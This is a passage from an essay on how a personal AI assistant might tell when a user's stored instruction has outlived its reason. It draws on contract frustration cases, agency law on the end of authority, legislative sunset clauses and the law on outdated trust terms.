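Models also misjudge whether a true reason still holds. In *STALE*, they often missed knock-on changes. Nakayashiki's agents seldom opened the record behind a prohibition, so a stored reason won't help unless something prompts the assistant to look at it. Recorded reasons can also become outdated. Chakrabarti cites research showing that programmers often change code without updating the comments beside it. Similarly, if the woman moved her limit to 9.30 for another reason, the old reason, "school run", might stay attached to the new rule.

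Chakrabarti warns that automated deletion would remove instructions whose reasons were real. He recommends that a person approve deletions and that software leave safety-relevant instructions alone.

### A format for recorded reasons

Chakrabarti's successful comments had fixed fields, including the evidence for a guess, the observation that would refute it, and any guesses already ruled out. The table adapts those fields for a personal assistant and adds others to address the objections above.

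| Field | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, in the user's words | "No meetings before 10" | A paraphrase can weaken a rule |
| Reason and its source | School run; she said so on 1 September | Keeps a stated reason apart from a model's guess |
| Other reasons | Asked on 1 September; none | People mention one reason of several |
| What would show that the reason has gone | New school, someone else takes her, she takes the bus | A vague reason is hard to check |
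| When to look | In July, and at the first nine o'clock invitation each term | Assistants seldom check prohibitions unprompted |
| What depends on it | Monday team call at 10.30 | Rules acquire new uses |
| What to do if the reason goes | Ask her, and decline early meetings until she answers | The assistant may be wrong |
| Last confirmed, and reasons ruled out | 1 September; none ruled out | Reasons go stale, and models repeat bad guesses |

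The woman shouldn't have to fill this in. When she gives the rule, the assistant can ask, "Is that just for the school run, or do you want your mornings free anyway?" Her answer supplies the reason, and any second one, while she still remembers them, and the assistant can draft the rest. The earlier rule wastes 8 minutes a year once it is out of date. If a recorded reason let the software catch three-quarters of changes, a question that took 15 seconds to answer would save that much time in about four months.

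If the assistant guessed the reason for an instruction, it should record the reason as a guess and state it when checking with the user: "I assumed this was for the school run. Is that right?" If the user edits the instruction, the assistant should check whether the recorded reason still applies.

Many preferences have no further reason, so the assistant should accept "I just like it" and occasionally ask whether the preference still holds. Some reasons are more private than the rules they explain. Adding "because of chemotherapy" to "No meetings on Tuesday mornings" would disclose the user's medical treatment to anyone who sees the instruction. A user in that position could leave the reason blank and give the assistant a date to ask again.

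## When do changed circumstances end a contract or an agent's authority?

A woman can drop a rule she made for her own mornings when the reason for it no longer applies. But if she has also signed a two-year contract with an after-school club, the club will expect its fees even after her daughter changes schools. Contract law starts from the principle that agreements bind (*pacta sunt servanda*). The exception is *rebus sic stantibus* ("as things stand"), the idea that people make promises on the assumption that circumstances won't change fundamentally. Courts and legislatures have accepted this exception under several names, nearly always in a narrow form.

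### Impossible or pointless

In May 1861, two promoters hired the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall in London for four days of concerts at £100 a day. Fire destroyed the hall before the first concert, through nobody's fault, and the promoters sued for what they had spent on advertising and preparations. In the English case *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), Justice Blackburn accepted that someone who makes an unconditional promise must keep it or pay damages, even if an accident makes it impossible. But both sides had counted on the hall existing, so he read an implied condition into the contract that excused them if it perished. He compared this to an author's promise to write a book, which the executors don't have to finish if the author dies.

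Forty years later, the Court of Appeal extended this to a contract that both sides could still have carried out. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use Krell's rooms in Pall Mall for two days in June 1902, when Edward VII's coronation procession was due to pass. The king fell ill and the procession was cancelled. Henry could still have used the rooms, and the written agreement didn't mention the coronation. But the court held that the procession was the foundation of the contract, and that Henry did not owe the £50 he had yet to pay. Lawyers call this frustration of purpose.

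The same court decided *Herne Bay Steam Boat Co v Hutton* differently. Hutton had hired a boat to take passengers to see the king review the fleet and to cruise around the ships. The king's illness cancelled the review, but the boat could still cruise around the fleet, so Hutton had to pay. "No meetings before 10" resembles the contract in *Krell* if the school run was its only purpose. It is closer to the one in *Herne Bay* if the woman now also uses the quiet hours for writing.

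### How much harder must it become?

Most changes make a promise more expensive to keep, but not impossible or pointless. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a firm agreed to build 78 houses in eight months for about £92,000. Because of shortages of labour and materials, the work took 22 months and cost about £115,000. The firm argued that the contract had ended and that it could therefore claim a fair price for the work instead of the agreed one.

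The House of Lords refused. Lord Radcliffe asked whether the new circumstances would make performance "radically different" from what the firm had promised. Building the same houses slowly and at a loss was not radically different. He also doubted Blackburn's implied condition, because two people can hardly have agreed, even silently, about an event neither expected. A court has to construct an answer because the parties now disagree, but an assistant can usually ask its user.

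American law excuses a party when an event that both sides had assumed would not happen makes performance impracticable, which is a somewhat easier standard to meet than impossibility. In *Mineral Park Land Co v Howard* (1916), bridge builders had promised to take all their gravel from one landowner. They stopped at the water level because extracting the rest would have cost ten to twelve times as much as usual, and California's Supreme Court excused them. But in *Transatlantic Financing Corp v United States* (1966), a federal appeals court left a shipping company to bear the extra cost of carrying wheat to Iran around Africa after the Suez Canal closed in 1956. That extra cost was about 14 per cent of the contract price.

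### Changing the bargain instead of ending it

In these English and American cases, the courts either enforced the contract as written or released the party from the rest of its promise. Since 2002, section 313 of the German Civil Code has instead let a party demand an adjustment to the contract when its basis has changed so seriously that holding the party to the original terms would be unreasonable. The party can end the contract only if no reasonable adjustment is possible.

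A clothing shop in Chemnitz, for example, had to close for a month in the first Covid lockdown and withheld its rent for April 2020. A regional court of appeal roughly halved the rent. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice agreed that the closure could justify a reduction, but it ruled that the rent should not be halved automatically and told the lower court to consider the shop's actual losses and any state aid.

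French civil courts long refused to adjust contracts to changed circumstances. In the *Canal de Craponne* case of 1876, landowners in Provence were paying for irrigation water at prices fixed in the 1560s, which no longer came close to covering the cost of running the canal. France's highest civil court overturned an increase that a lower court had allowed.

Article 1195 of the Civil Code changed this for contracts made since October 2016. If an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively costly for a party that did not accept the risk, that party can ask to renegotiate but must keep performing in the meantime. If the talks fail, the parties can agree to end the contract or jointly ask a judge to adapt it. If they can't agree on either within a reasonable time, one party alone can ask the judge to revise or end it.

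An assistant could follow the same order, keeping the woman's rule in force while it asks her. She might change the rule to 9.30 or to alternate weeks instead of ending it.

### Treaties

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) applies the exception to states, but is worded to discourage its use. A state may not rely on a fundamental change of circumstances to end or leave a treaty unless the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state can't use the article if the treaty fixes a boundary or if the state caused the change by breaking its obligations.

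The leading case concerns a system of dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in 1992, citing the collapse of communism, the project's reduced economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment of 1997, the International Court of Justice held that none of these changes met the test. The two countries' political systems were not an essential basis of a treaty about energy, navigation and flood control, and the loss of profitability did not radically change what each side had to do. Advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had provisions to account for them. The court held that the treaty was still in force, although both sides had broken it.

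### Why the contract tests are too strict for a preference

The tests differ in wording but share most of their elements. The table compares them with the woman's rule.

| Element | Why a court requires it | "No meetings before 10" |
|---|---|---|
| The change removes a basic assumption | A disappointed party could otherwise escape any bad bargain | The school run was the reason for the rule |
| The parties did not foresee it | They could have written a clause to deal with it | She knew that the child would leave in July |
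| The party seeking release is not at fault | People should not profit from events they cause | She may have chosen the new school herself |
| The contract does not assign the risk | The price may already reflect who bears it | Relevant only if she said how long the rule should last |
| The bargain ends, or a court adapts it | Each result divides the loss differently | She can end or change the rule as she likes |

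The second and third elements would keep many outdated preferences in force. People usually know that children grow up and jobs end, and they often cause the change themselves. *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935) shows how strict courts can be when a party causes the change. A company that had chartered a fishing trawler received three licences for its five boats and assigned them all to others. The Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, held that the company still had to pay for the trawler because its own choice had left that boat without a licence.

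These requirements protect the other party. The trawler's owner was relying on the hire, just as the after-school club relies on its fees. When a woman changes her mind about her own mornings, nobody is relying on the old rule in that way. The assistant loses no income if the rule lapses, and it has no claim to go on applying it. So she shouldn't have to show that the change was unexpected or that she didn't cause it. If a change removes her reason for the rule, that should be enough for the assistant to doubt it, even if the same change wouldn't end a contract.

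### When an agent's authority ends

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is a closer model. Its main summaries in the United States are the Restatements, which are published by a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers and often followed by courts. Under the 1958 Restatement (Second) of Agency, an agent's authority ended when a specified event occurred or, if no term was set, after a reasonable time. It also ended when conditions had changed so much that the agent should infer that the principal, the person they acted for, would no longer consent.

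Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example in which a principal asks an agent to buy silver, and the price doubles overnight. A contract to buy the silver would survive, because buying it is still possible and may still make sense. But the agent should realise that the principal had a different price in mind and may no longer want the silver. According to US Legal's *Duration and Termination of Agency*, a change like this can also suspend the agent's authority without ending it. An assistant might likewise treat the school-run rule as suspended in August.

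*Beaucar v. Bristol Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Kosicki, 1969), a Connecticut appeal, applied the reasonable-time rule in section 105 of the Restatement (Second). Hubert Pons, an 84-year-old hospital patient, signed a power of attorney in January 1966 authorising his niece to act for him. She put it in a metal box and first showed copies to his two banks in November, when she asked to withdraw about $12,600 in total. Both banks refused, and he died 15 days later.

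The power was invalid anyway, because Pons had not been competent to sign it. But the court in Kosicki also upheld the trial court's finding that a nine-month delay would have ended a valid power. The reasonable period depends on factors such as the kind of act, the formality of the authorisation and the likelihood that the principal's purposes will change. That likelihood is close to a hazard rate, and a court considers it case by case. Nine months was too long for an emergency document signed in hospital, but that is not a general limit.

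Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends as the parties agreed, or when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". The rule no longer lists a reasonable time separately, so the age of an instruction presumably counts as one circumstance among others.

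The Restatement (Third) also gives more weight to what the agent knows. Under the older version, a principal's death or loss of mental capacity generally ended the agent's authority even if the agent hadn't heard about it. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* criticised the earlier Restatements for overlooking people who had dealt with the agent in good faith. Under the newer version, death ends the authority only when the agent has notice of it. Loss of capacity ends it only if the loss is permanent or declared by a court, and the agent has notice of it.

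Legislatures have preferred to list the events that end authority granted in a formal document. The Maine Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* lists events including the principal's death, a revocation and any end point written into the document. Maine based its statute on the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, under which a power of attorney doesn't lapse merely because it is old, unless the document says otherwise. But a spouse's authority as agent normally ends when somebody files for divorce. With event-triggered expiry like this, a bank can check a court filing, which is easier than checking a judgement about what the principal would want.

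Lists can be incomplete, however. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Termination of Agencies* criticized a list in the province's statute for omitting the passage of time, completion of the task, frustration and illegality. A fixed list of life events for an AI assistant would have similar gaps, so the assistant would also need a general test like the one in section 3.09.

### Applying agency law to the school run

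An AI assistant is probably not an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that the common law doesn't recognise AI systems as agents, and uses agency law only to analyse the problems they raise. In the published version, Kolt (2026) warns that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and incentives, may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, also finds the existing tools inadequate but wants to adapt them.

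The test of what the agent reasonably believes adapts fairly easily to AI assistants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses it to work out how far an instruction extends. An agent with an urgent delivery and no directions about how to send it probably has implied authority to pay for an expensive courier. The Restatement (Third) applies the test when the agent acts, so a belief that was reasonable in May could be unreasonable by October.

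If the woman's assistant has heard nothing about the school, it would still have authority under agency law to decline a nine o'clock invitation in October, even though the rule no longer serves her. If she mentions the bus, the assistant has reason to doubt that she still wants it to decline. But losing the authority to decline a meeting doesn't give it authority to accept one. Unless she has given it general control of her calendar, the assistant should leave the invitation open and show it to her.

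Harder cases arise when the assistant has the evidence but hasn't connected it with the rule. According to US Legal, a person who has reason to know the relevant facts may not need express notice that an agency has ended. A human secretary who had read an email about a bus pass might be expected to connect it with the mornings. But an assistant may have access to ten years of email, and in *STALE* some models missed such a connection even when given both remarks. A sensible standard is to hold the assistant to what a competent secretary would infer from the messages it has processed. Current systems can't meet a standard that treats everything in an inbox as known, and counting only what the assistant has worked out would excuse it for working out very little.

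A user's long silence is also weaker evidence that an arrangement should continue than silence is in business. If a principal and agent carry on after a one-year contract ends, courts presume that they have renewed it for another year, according to US Legal. That presumption makes sense when both can see the work continuing. If the woman had said "until July" and the assistant was still declining early meetings in September, her silence would be little evidence that she wanted it to, because she may not have seen the invitations.

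In the 1869 New York judgment *Kip v. Howes*, Jones explains why courts presume that changed circumstances end an agent's authority. A broker, Anderson, had authority to repay a $30,000 loan for Morse & Co. and collect the securities it had pledged. The lenders refused to hand them over until the firm settled a separate claim, which Anderson had no authority to settle. Jones reasoned that a principal will not normally continue an authority that has become "inapplicable and of no use". But the presumption starts only once the news has had time to reach the principal. Jones allowed at most a day for this, since everyone worked in the same part of the city.

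The firm presumably remembered that it had authorised Anderson but had to learn that the situation had changed. Users of assistants tend to have the opposite problem. The woman knows at once that the school run has ended, but she may have forgotten that the rule exists, so her failure to withdraw it is weak evidence that she still wants it.

### Other people may be relying on the rule

A good reply to the argument for a lower threshold is that other people, like the colleague abroad who sends the woman drafts in the morning, may depend on even a private rule. The woman may also have relied on the rule herself when she joined a gym class at 9. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) criticises computer scientists for paying too little attention to third parties, who are central to agency law.

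Agency law can protect outsiders who deal with an agent after the agent's actual authority has ended. The agent may still have apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal has done, that the agent may act. Under the Restatement (Third), apparent authority can outlast actual authority and ends when the outsider's belief stops being reasonable. Similarly, the Montana statute *Circumstances that terminate agency* ends an agency only for people who have notice that it has ended.

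Suppose a user tells an assistant to order coffee for the office every month, and the office then closes. The assistant should stop ordering as soon as it has good reason to think nobody wants the coffee. But if it places one more order before stopping, the shop may be entitled to payment, because the shop had no way to know about the closure. The instruction can therefore end before the shop's rights do.

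The colleague abroad has no such right to the woman's mornings, though she would probably want to warn him before filling them with meetings. The assistant should still ask her about the rule, and mention him when it does. Her gym class is also easy to handle if it is in her calendar, since the assistant can see that 9 o'clock is taken.

An assistant should be more cautious about dropping an instruction that carries out a contract. If a user has told an assistant to pay the rent on the first of each month, a change of address in an email is good evidence that the user has moved, but not that the lease has ended. Stopping payment could put the user in breach, so the assistant should keep paying until the user confirms that the lease is over. The lower threshold suits instructions that concern only the user, and the threshold should rise with how much other people could lose.

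*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving outsiders a verifiable record of when, how and under what conditions an AI system may act for someone. The coffee shop could check such a record before accepting an order, and an end date in it would protect both sides. The record would help less when circumstances changed, because it would still show the assistant as authorised until somebody reported that the office had closed.

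## Do sunset clauses make legislatures reconsider old laws?

Legislatures have long attached sunset clauses to some laws, which end the law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Most laws stay in force if legislators do nothing, so opponents need a majority to repeal them. When a law has a sunset clause, its supporters need a majority to keep it past that date.

### Jefferson's 19 years

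Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to end this way. In a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation can't bind the next. Using a French table of 23,994 deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and he rounded this up to 19 years as the limit for a law. He based the limit on how long the people who made a law would live, rather than how long their reasons for it would last, so it would be the same for a quarantine rule that might be pointless within a year and a law against murder that would be just as useful to their grandchildren.

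Jefferson thought each generation's power to repeal laws was no substitute for expiry, because factions, bribery, unequal representation and procedural checks all obstruct new legislation. A law could therefore stay in force after the majority that wanted it was gone.

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, that the same obstacles would hinder the renewal of good laws. Most property rights depended on legislation, so a missed renewal would set off a struggle over who owned what, and property would lose value as each deadline approached. He also argued that the living owed something for improvements the dead had left them, and for debts such as the cost of repelling an invader. He preferred to treat people as tacitly accepting an old law if they hadn't objected to it. Still, he liked Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens for later generations.

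Suppose 20 out of 100 laws have become useless, and a legislature holds only half the votes it should. If the laws are permanent, it repeals 10 of the useless ones and keeps all 80 useful ones. If every law expires unless renewed, all 20 useless laws end, but so do 40 of the useful ones. The legislature could prevent this by renewing all 100 in a single vote, but then it would keep all 20 useless laws, twice as many as if the laws were permanent. Expiry helps only if legislators have time to consider each law and can tell which ones are still useful.

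### Reviews of state agencies

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976. By 1983, more than half of the American states had followed, according to a report that year by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which runs one of the longest-lasting schemes.

Since 1977, Texas has put end dates on most of its agencies, and the legislature has to pass a bill to keep an agency past its date, typically for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the procedure. The agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then investigate, beginning with whether the state still needs the agency, and publish their recommendations. After a public hearing, the commission's ten legislators and two members of the public vote on what to propose to the legislature. These steps take up to 16 months in the current cycle. If no bill passes,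 the agency has up to a year to wind down. The end dates are staggered, so the commission reviews about 22 of the 134 bodies on its schedule every two years.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. These reviews led the Texas legislature to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7 per cent of the number of reviews, and to abolish another 54 but merge their work or move it elsewhere. In 2025, for example, the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by not renewing it, but moved the lottery to another department.

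The Sunset Advisory Commission also claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985. It had earlier estimated about $25 per dollar for 1982 to 2013. Both figures rely on forecasts of what each change would save, and the state might have made some of the changes anyway.

Reviews have mostly changed agencies rather than closed them. The Texas legislature has adopted 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations since 2001. After a review in 2018–19, the state cut the number of alcohol licence and permit types from 75 to 36. Before then, its alcohol laws had hardly changed since 1935, despite four decades of sunset reviews.

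Richard Kearney's 1990 survey, *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience*, found that 36 states had adopted sunset laws and a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took legislators and their staff a lot of time, attracted lobbying from the professions under review, and closed few important agencies.

A deadline can also endanger an agency that nearly everyone wants. Texas needed a special legislative session to save its transport department after a renewal bill failed in 2009, according to the Texas Comptroller. It needed another in 2017, after a dispute over unrelated bills held up the renewal of the state medical board, which licenses doctors.

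### Section 702 and its deadlines

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those targets, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search for those messages without a warrant. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an end date (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025) and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

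These renewals did lead to changes. In a fact sheet, Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, credits the 2024 renewal with more than 50 reforms. The FBI's reported searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The renewal doesn't explain the whole drop, because it wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. A renewal bill can also expand a power, and Goitein objected that the 2024 law greatly widened the range of companies that must assist.

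Congress missed the 2026 deadline to renew Section 702. In April the House passed a renewal to 2029, attached to an unrelated bill along with a ban on a central bank digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Six days later the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* attributes that defeat to Democrats who wouldn't support the extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence. Section 702 expired on 12 June. It had never expired before, according to DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026).

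The surveillance continued after the lapse because the transition rules keep existing orders in force until their own end dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. In March, a court had approved a year of collection, and that approval expires on 17 March 2027. The new intelligence director testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection. Supporters hoped to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential, but by 18 November negotiators hadn't settled whether to include it. More than two dozen groups objected to this plan in a letter covered by Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, because legislators would have no separate debate or vote on requiring a warrant.

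Legislators also lacked an important court opinion. The court that approved the March order had found problems with how analysts searched for Americans' messages. The law required the government to publish the court's opinion or a summary by 13 September, but it had released neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK. The sunset deadline forced Congress to vote but did not ensure that members knew how the programme was working.

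### Programmes funded after their date

Some end dates have almost no effect. For example, an authorisation of appropriations is guidance from Congress on how much money a programme should get. It is separate from the law that creates the programme, so the programme can continue after the authorisation expires if Congress still funds it. House and Senate rules can block such funding, but Congress often waives them.

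The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) found 1,447 authorisations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year. It could link 512 of them to current funding, which came to $494 billion. In the office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, 49 per cent of the expired authorisations were at least ten years out of date, and the oldest had lapsed in 1980.

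An end date doesn't make legislators review a programme if they can ignore the date without consequence. That doesn't mean Congress is wasting the $494 billion, since veterans' health care was for years the largest item on the list.

### Ending thousands of rules at once

In September 2022 the British government introduced a bill under which most of the EU law Britain had kept after Brexit would have lapsed on 31 December 2023 unless ministers saved it. Officials didn't have a complete list of what would lapse. The government's catalogue had about 2,400 entries in mid-2022 and roughly twice as many by the following spring.

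In May 2023 the government reversed the default. The Act that Parliament passed that June revoked only the laws on a list of about 600, many of them already obsolete. Kemi Badenoch, the minister responsible, explained that departments had been concentrating on which laws to preserve instead of on reform. The remaining laws stay in force unless someone changes them, and the Act gave ministers until 23 June 2026 to revoke or replace them by a quicker route than passing a new Act.

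On 9 April 2025, US President Donald Trump ordered several agencies to add end dates to their energy regulations by 30 September 2025, generally one year away for existing regulations and five for new ones. Before a regulation lapses, the agency must invite public comment on its costs and benefits, and can then extend it for up to five years at a time. The order doesn't end any regulation itself, because each agency first has to amend its own rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate gas pipelines and electricity transmission, moved to add end dates to some of its rules in October 2025. Even for an agency that met the deadline, the first one-year dates would fall around the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to judge whether agencies will review these regulations or extend them routinely.

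### Is a second vote worth having?

*Temporary Legislation* (2007), by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen, defends end dates for laws because they let a legislature decide again with better information. A legislature that responds to an attack or a financial crash knows little about how well its remedy will work. If the law is temporary, the legislature can look at the results before deciding whether to renew it.

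Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, argues that temporary tax provisions instead give legislators repeated chances to seek support from the people who benefit. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. A company would probably spend less to lobby for a two-year benefit than for a permanent one, but it has to keep lobbying. The people who would gain from ending the credit each have little at stake, so they may not lobby at all.

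The Texas reviews somewhat support Gersen's argument, because staff gather evidence before each vote and legislators usually act on it. Section 702 is evidence for both sides, since its deadlines led to real reforms but also to disputes over an unrelated appointment and an elections bill. Where legislators renewed laws routinely or funded expired programmes anyway, the end date added little. Most of the benefit seems to come from the review, and the deadline helps by making legislators hold one.

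### Review dates for an assistant's rules

Jefferson's main argument for expiry hardly applies to the woman with the 10 o'clock rule, because no faction or committee can stop her from repealing it with one sentence. But she may have forgotten the rule, so leaving it in place isn't necessarily the tacit assent Madison described. She therefore needs the reminder a sunset clause provides more than the automatic expiry.

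Texas's staggered dates would be easy to copy. An assistant with 24 stored rules could review two a month. It shouldn't combine the review with something the user is bound to accept, such as new terms of service, as Congress might do by attaching Section 702's renewal to the defence bill. If the assistant asks whether to keep a rule and also offers to extend it to Fridays, the extension should be a separate choice.

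Before a rule comes up for review in July, the assistant could count the invitations it has declined under that rule. Asking "I've declined 14 early meetings since September. Are you still doing the school run?" would give the woman new information, which is what Gersen wants from a second vote. An assistant that deleted everything at New Year would have the same flaw as the British bill and, like the bulk deletions in CLAUDE.md files, would lose rules that people still need.

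If the woman keeps the rule, the assistant should record why, perhaps as "kept in July, because she now writes before 10". At the next review, the assistant would then ask about her writing instead of a school run that ended a year earlier. The Texas commission updates each published report with its own decisions and then the legislature's, so the next reviewers can see what happened last time.

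## How long may a will or trust go on giving orders?

The woman can answer when her assistant asks about the school run, but someone who leaves instructions in a will can't, because a will takes effect only when its author dies. A trust can prolong this problem for generations. The person who creates it, the settlor, hands property to trustees, who must manage it on the settlor's terms for other people or a charity. An agent's authority usually ends when the principal dies, but trustees must keep following the settlor's terms after the settlor's death.

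The law restricts how far into the future the instructions in a will or trust can apply, lets courts change terms that no longer work, and automatically cancels some gifts after events such as divorce.

### Lives in being plus 21 years

Starting in the 17th century, English judges developed the rule against perpetuities to stop landowners from deciding for ever who would own the family estate. Under the traditional rule, a gift to a future owner is valid only if any right to it is certain to be settled within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the gift was made (a "life in being").

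Suppose Rose dies on 1 March 2026. Her will lets her daughter Anna, who has no children, live in the family house for life, and then gives it to Anna's first child to reach 25. The period lasts for Anna's life plus 21 years. If she had a son in 2040 and died in 2041, it would end in 2062, three years before he turned 25. Because this could happen, the gift to the child is void from the start, even if Anna has a child in 2027 and lives to 90. If Rose had written "21" instead of "25", the gift would have been valid, since any child of Anna's would reach 21 within 21 years of her death.

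A well-drafted trust can still last for more than a century. Rose could have set the limit at 21 years after the death of the last survivor among her relatives alive in 2026. If that survivor was born in 2026 and lived to 90, the period would end in 2137.

The traditional rule was notoriously hard to apply. In *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961), California's Supreme Court held that a lawyer who misapplied it when drafting a will had not been negligent, because so many competent lawyers had made mistakes with it. A 1986 model law, adopted by many US states, also accepts any gift that in fact takes effect within 90 years. South Dakota had already abolished the rule in 1983, and Florida now lets new trusts last 1,000 years.

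Supporters of abolition argue that people who could give their money away outright should also be free to attach lasting terms to it. They add that modern trustees can usually sell what they hold, so a long trust need not keep land off the market. States also have a commercial motive, because long trusts bring fees to local banks and lawyers.

Critics reply, much as Jefferson did, that property should serve the living. A settlor in 2026 can't know who her descendants will be in 2326 or what they will need. If every descendant has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, the tenth generation will have 1,024 members, and none of them will be able to renegotiate the terms they depend on.

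A fixed limit, like Jefferson's 19 years, applies whether or not an instruction still makes sense. Charitable trusts can generally last for ever, so the law relies on courts to change their outdated terms.

### Changing the method or the purpose

Under the doctrine of deviation, a court can let trustees depart from a term that changed circumstances have made outdated. Many states have adopted section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. The Massachusetts version, *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412*, lets a court change a trust's terms, or end the trust, if the settlor (the person who created the trust) did not anticipate the new circumstances and the change will further the trust's purposes. The court must follow the settlor's probable intent as far as practicable. It can also change administrative terms that have become impracticable or wasteful.

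For example, a settlor might leave shares in her furniture company to support her brother and forbid the trustees to sell them. If the company starts to fail, a court could allow the sale because her main aim was to support him.

Cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", applies when the purpose of a charitable gift has failed. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) quotes the traditional test, which requires that the purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and that the donor had a more general wish to help charity. A court can then choose another purpose within that general wish. For example, a fund for polio patients in a town that no longer has any might go to children with other illnesses.

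### A fund that outgrew its county

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left most of her estate to care for the county's needy and for other charitable purposes there. It was mainly stock in an oil company. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) puts its value at $7.6 million, while the tax authorities used a figure of about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the stock for $253 million, and by early 1987 the fund was worth about $450 million.

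The San Francisco Foundation distributed the money and served five counties, of which Marin was the richest. The foundation recalls in *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* that it gave far more in Marin each year than in the other four counties combined. Its rules allowed it to change a donor's restrictions only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 the vote split four to two, with one abstention, so the foundation asked a court to apply cy-près instead.

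The foundation argued that spending everything in Marin was "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient" when the neighbouring counties needed the money more, though it did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs. Its director had written a year earlier that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the fund's income and would probably do so for at least five more years.

The judge excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation could still try to show that its Marin grants had been inefficient, but that meant criticising work it had praised for years. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its request and resigned as trustee. Some of its allies continued the case, but in August 1986 the judge refused to change the trust, and nobody appealed. More than $12 million in lawyers' fees came out of the fund.

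John Simon, a Yale professor, thought that Mrs Buck might have wanted to share such an unexpected fortune with Marin's neighbours. The judge found that she meant the money for Marin whatever its value. Her lawyer remembered that she and her husband had thought the stock was worth much more than its market price and had told him not to sell it. This gives the judge's finding some support, because she had at least expected the fund to grow.

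### A gallery that was running out of money

Albert Barnes collected paintings by Cézanne, Matisse and Renoir. In 1922 he set up a foundation to teach people about art, with a gallery in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. The foundation's governing document required the paintings to stay "in exactly the places they are" after he and his wife died.

The foundation had a large endowment when Barnes died in 1951, but by 2002 lawsuits and his restrictions on investment had used up much of it. Other charities offered to help raise $150 million if the foundation moved to central Philadelphia and expanded its board from five trustees to 15. Goldman, who admits that he wanted the gallery near his flat, describes in *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* how Judge Stanley Ott handled the request.

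In January 2004, Ott allowed the larger board but not yet the move. He wanted proof that moving was the least drastic change that would stabilise the foundation, and told it to find out whether it could raise $50 million or more by selling land or art that did not hang in the gallery. In December, after six more days of hearings, he approved the move. He agreed that the foundation had to relocate to avoid going broke, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). The new building would recreate the old rooms and keep the paintings in the arrangements Barnes had used for teaching.

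In 2011 Ott declined to reopen the decision, as the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation’s disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011) reports. Barnes had almost never lent a painting, but in July 2023 the same court let the foundation lend some works and temporarily move others within the building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023).

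### Why one court refused and the other agreed

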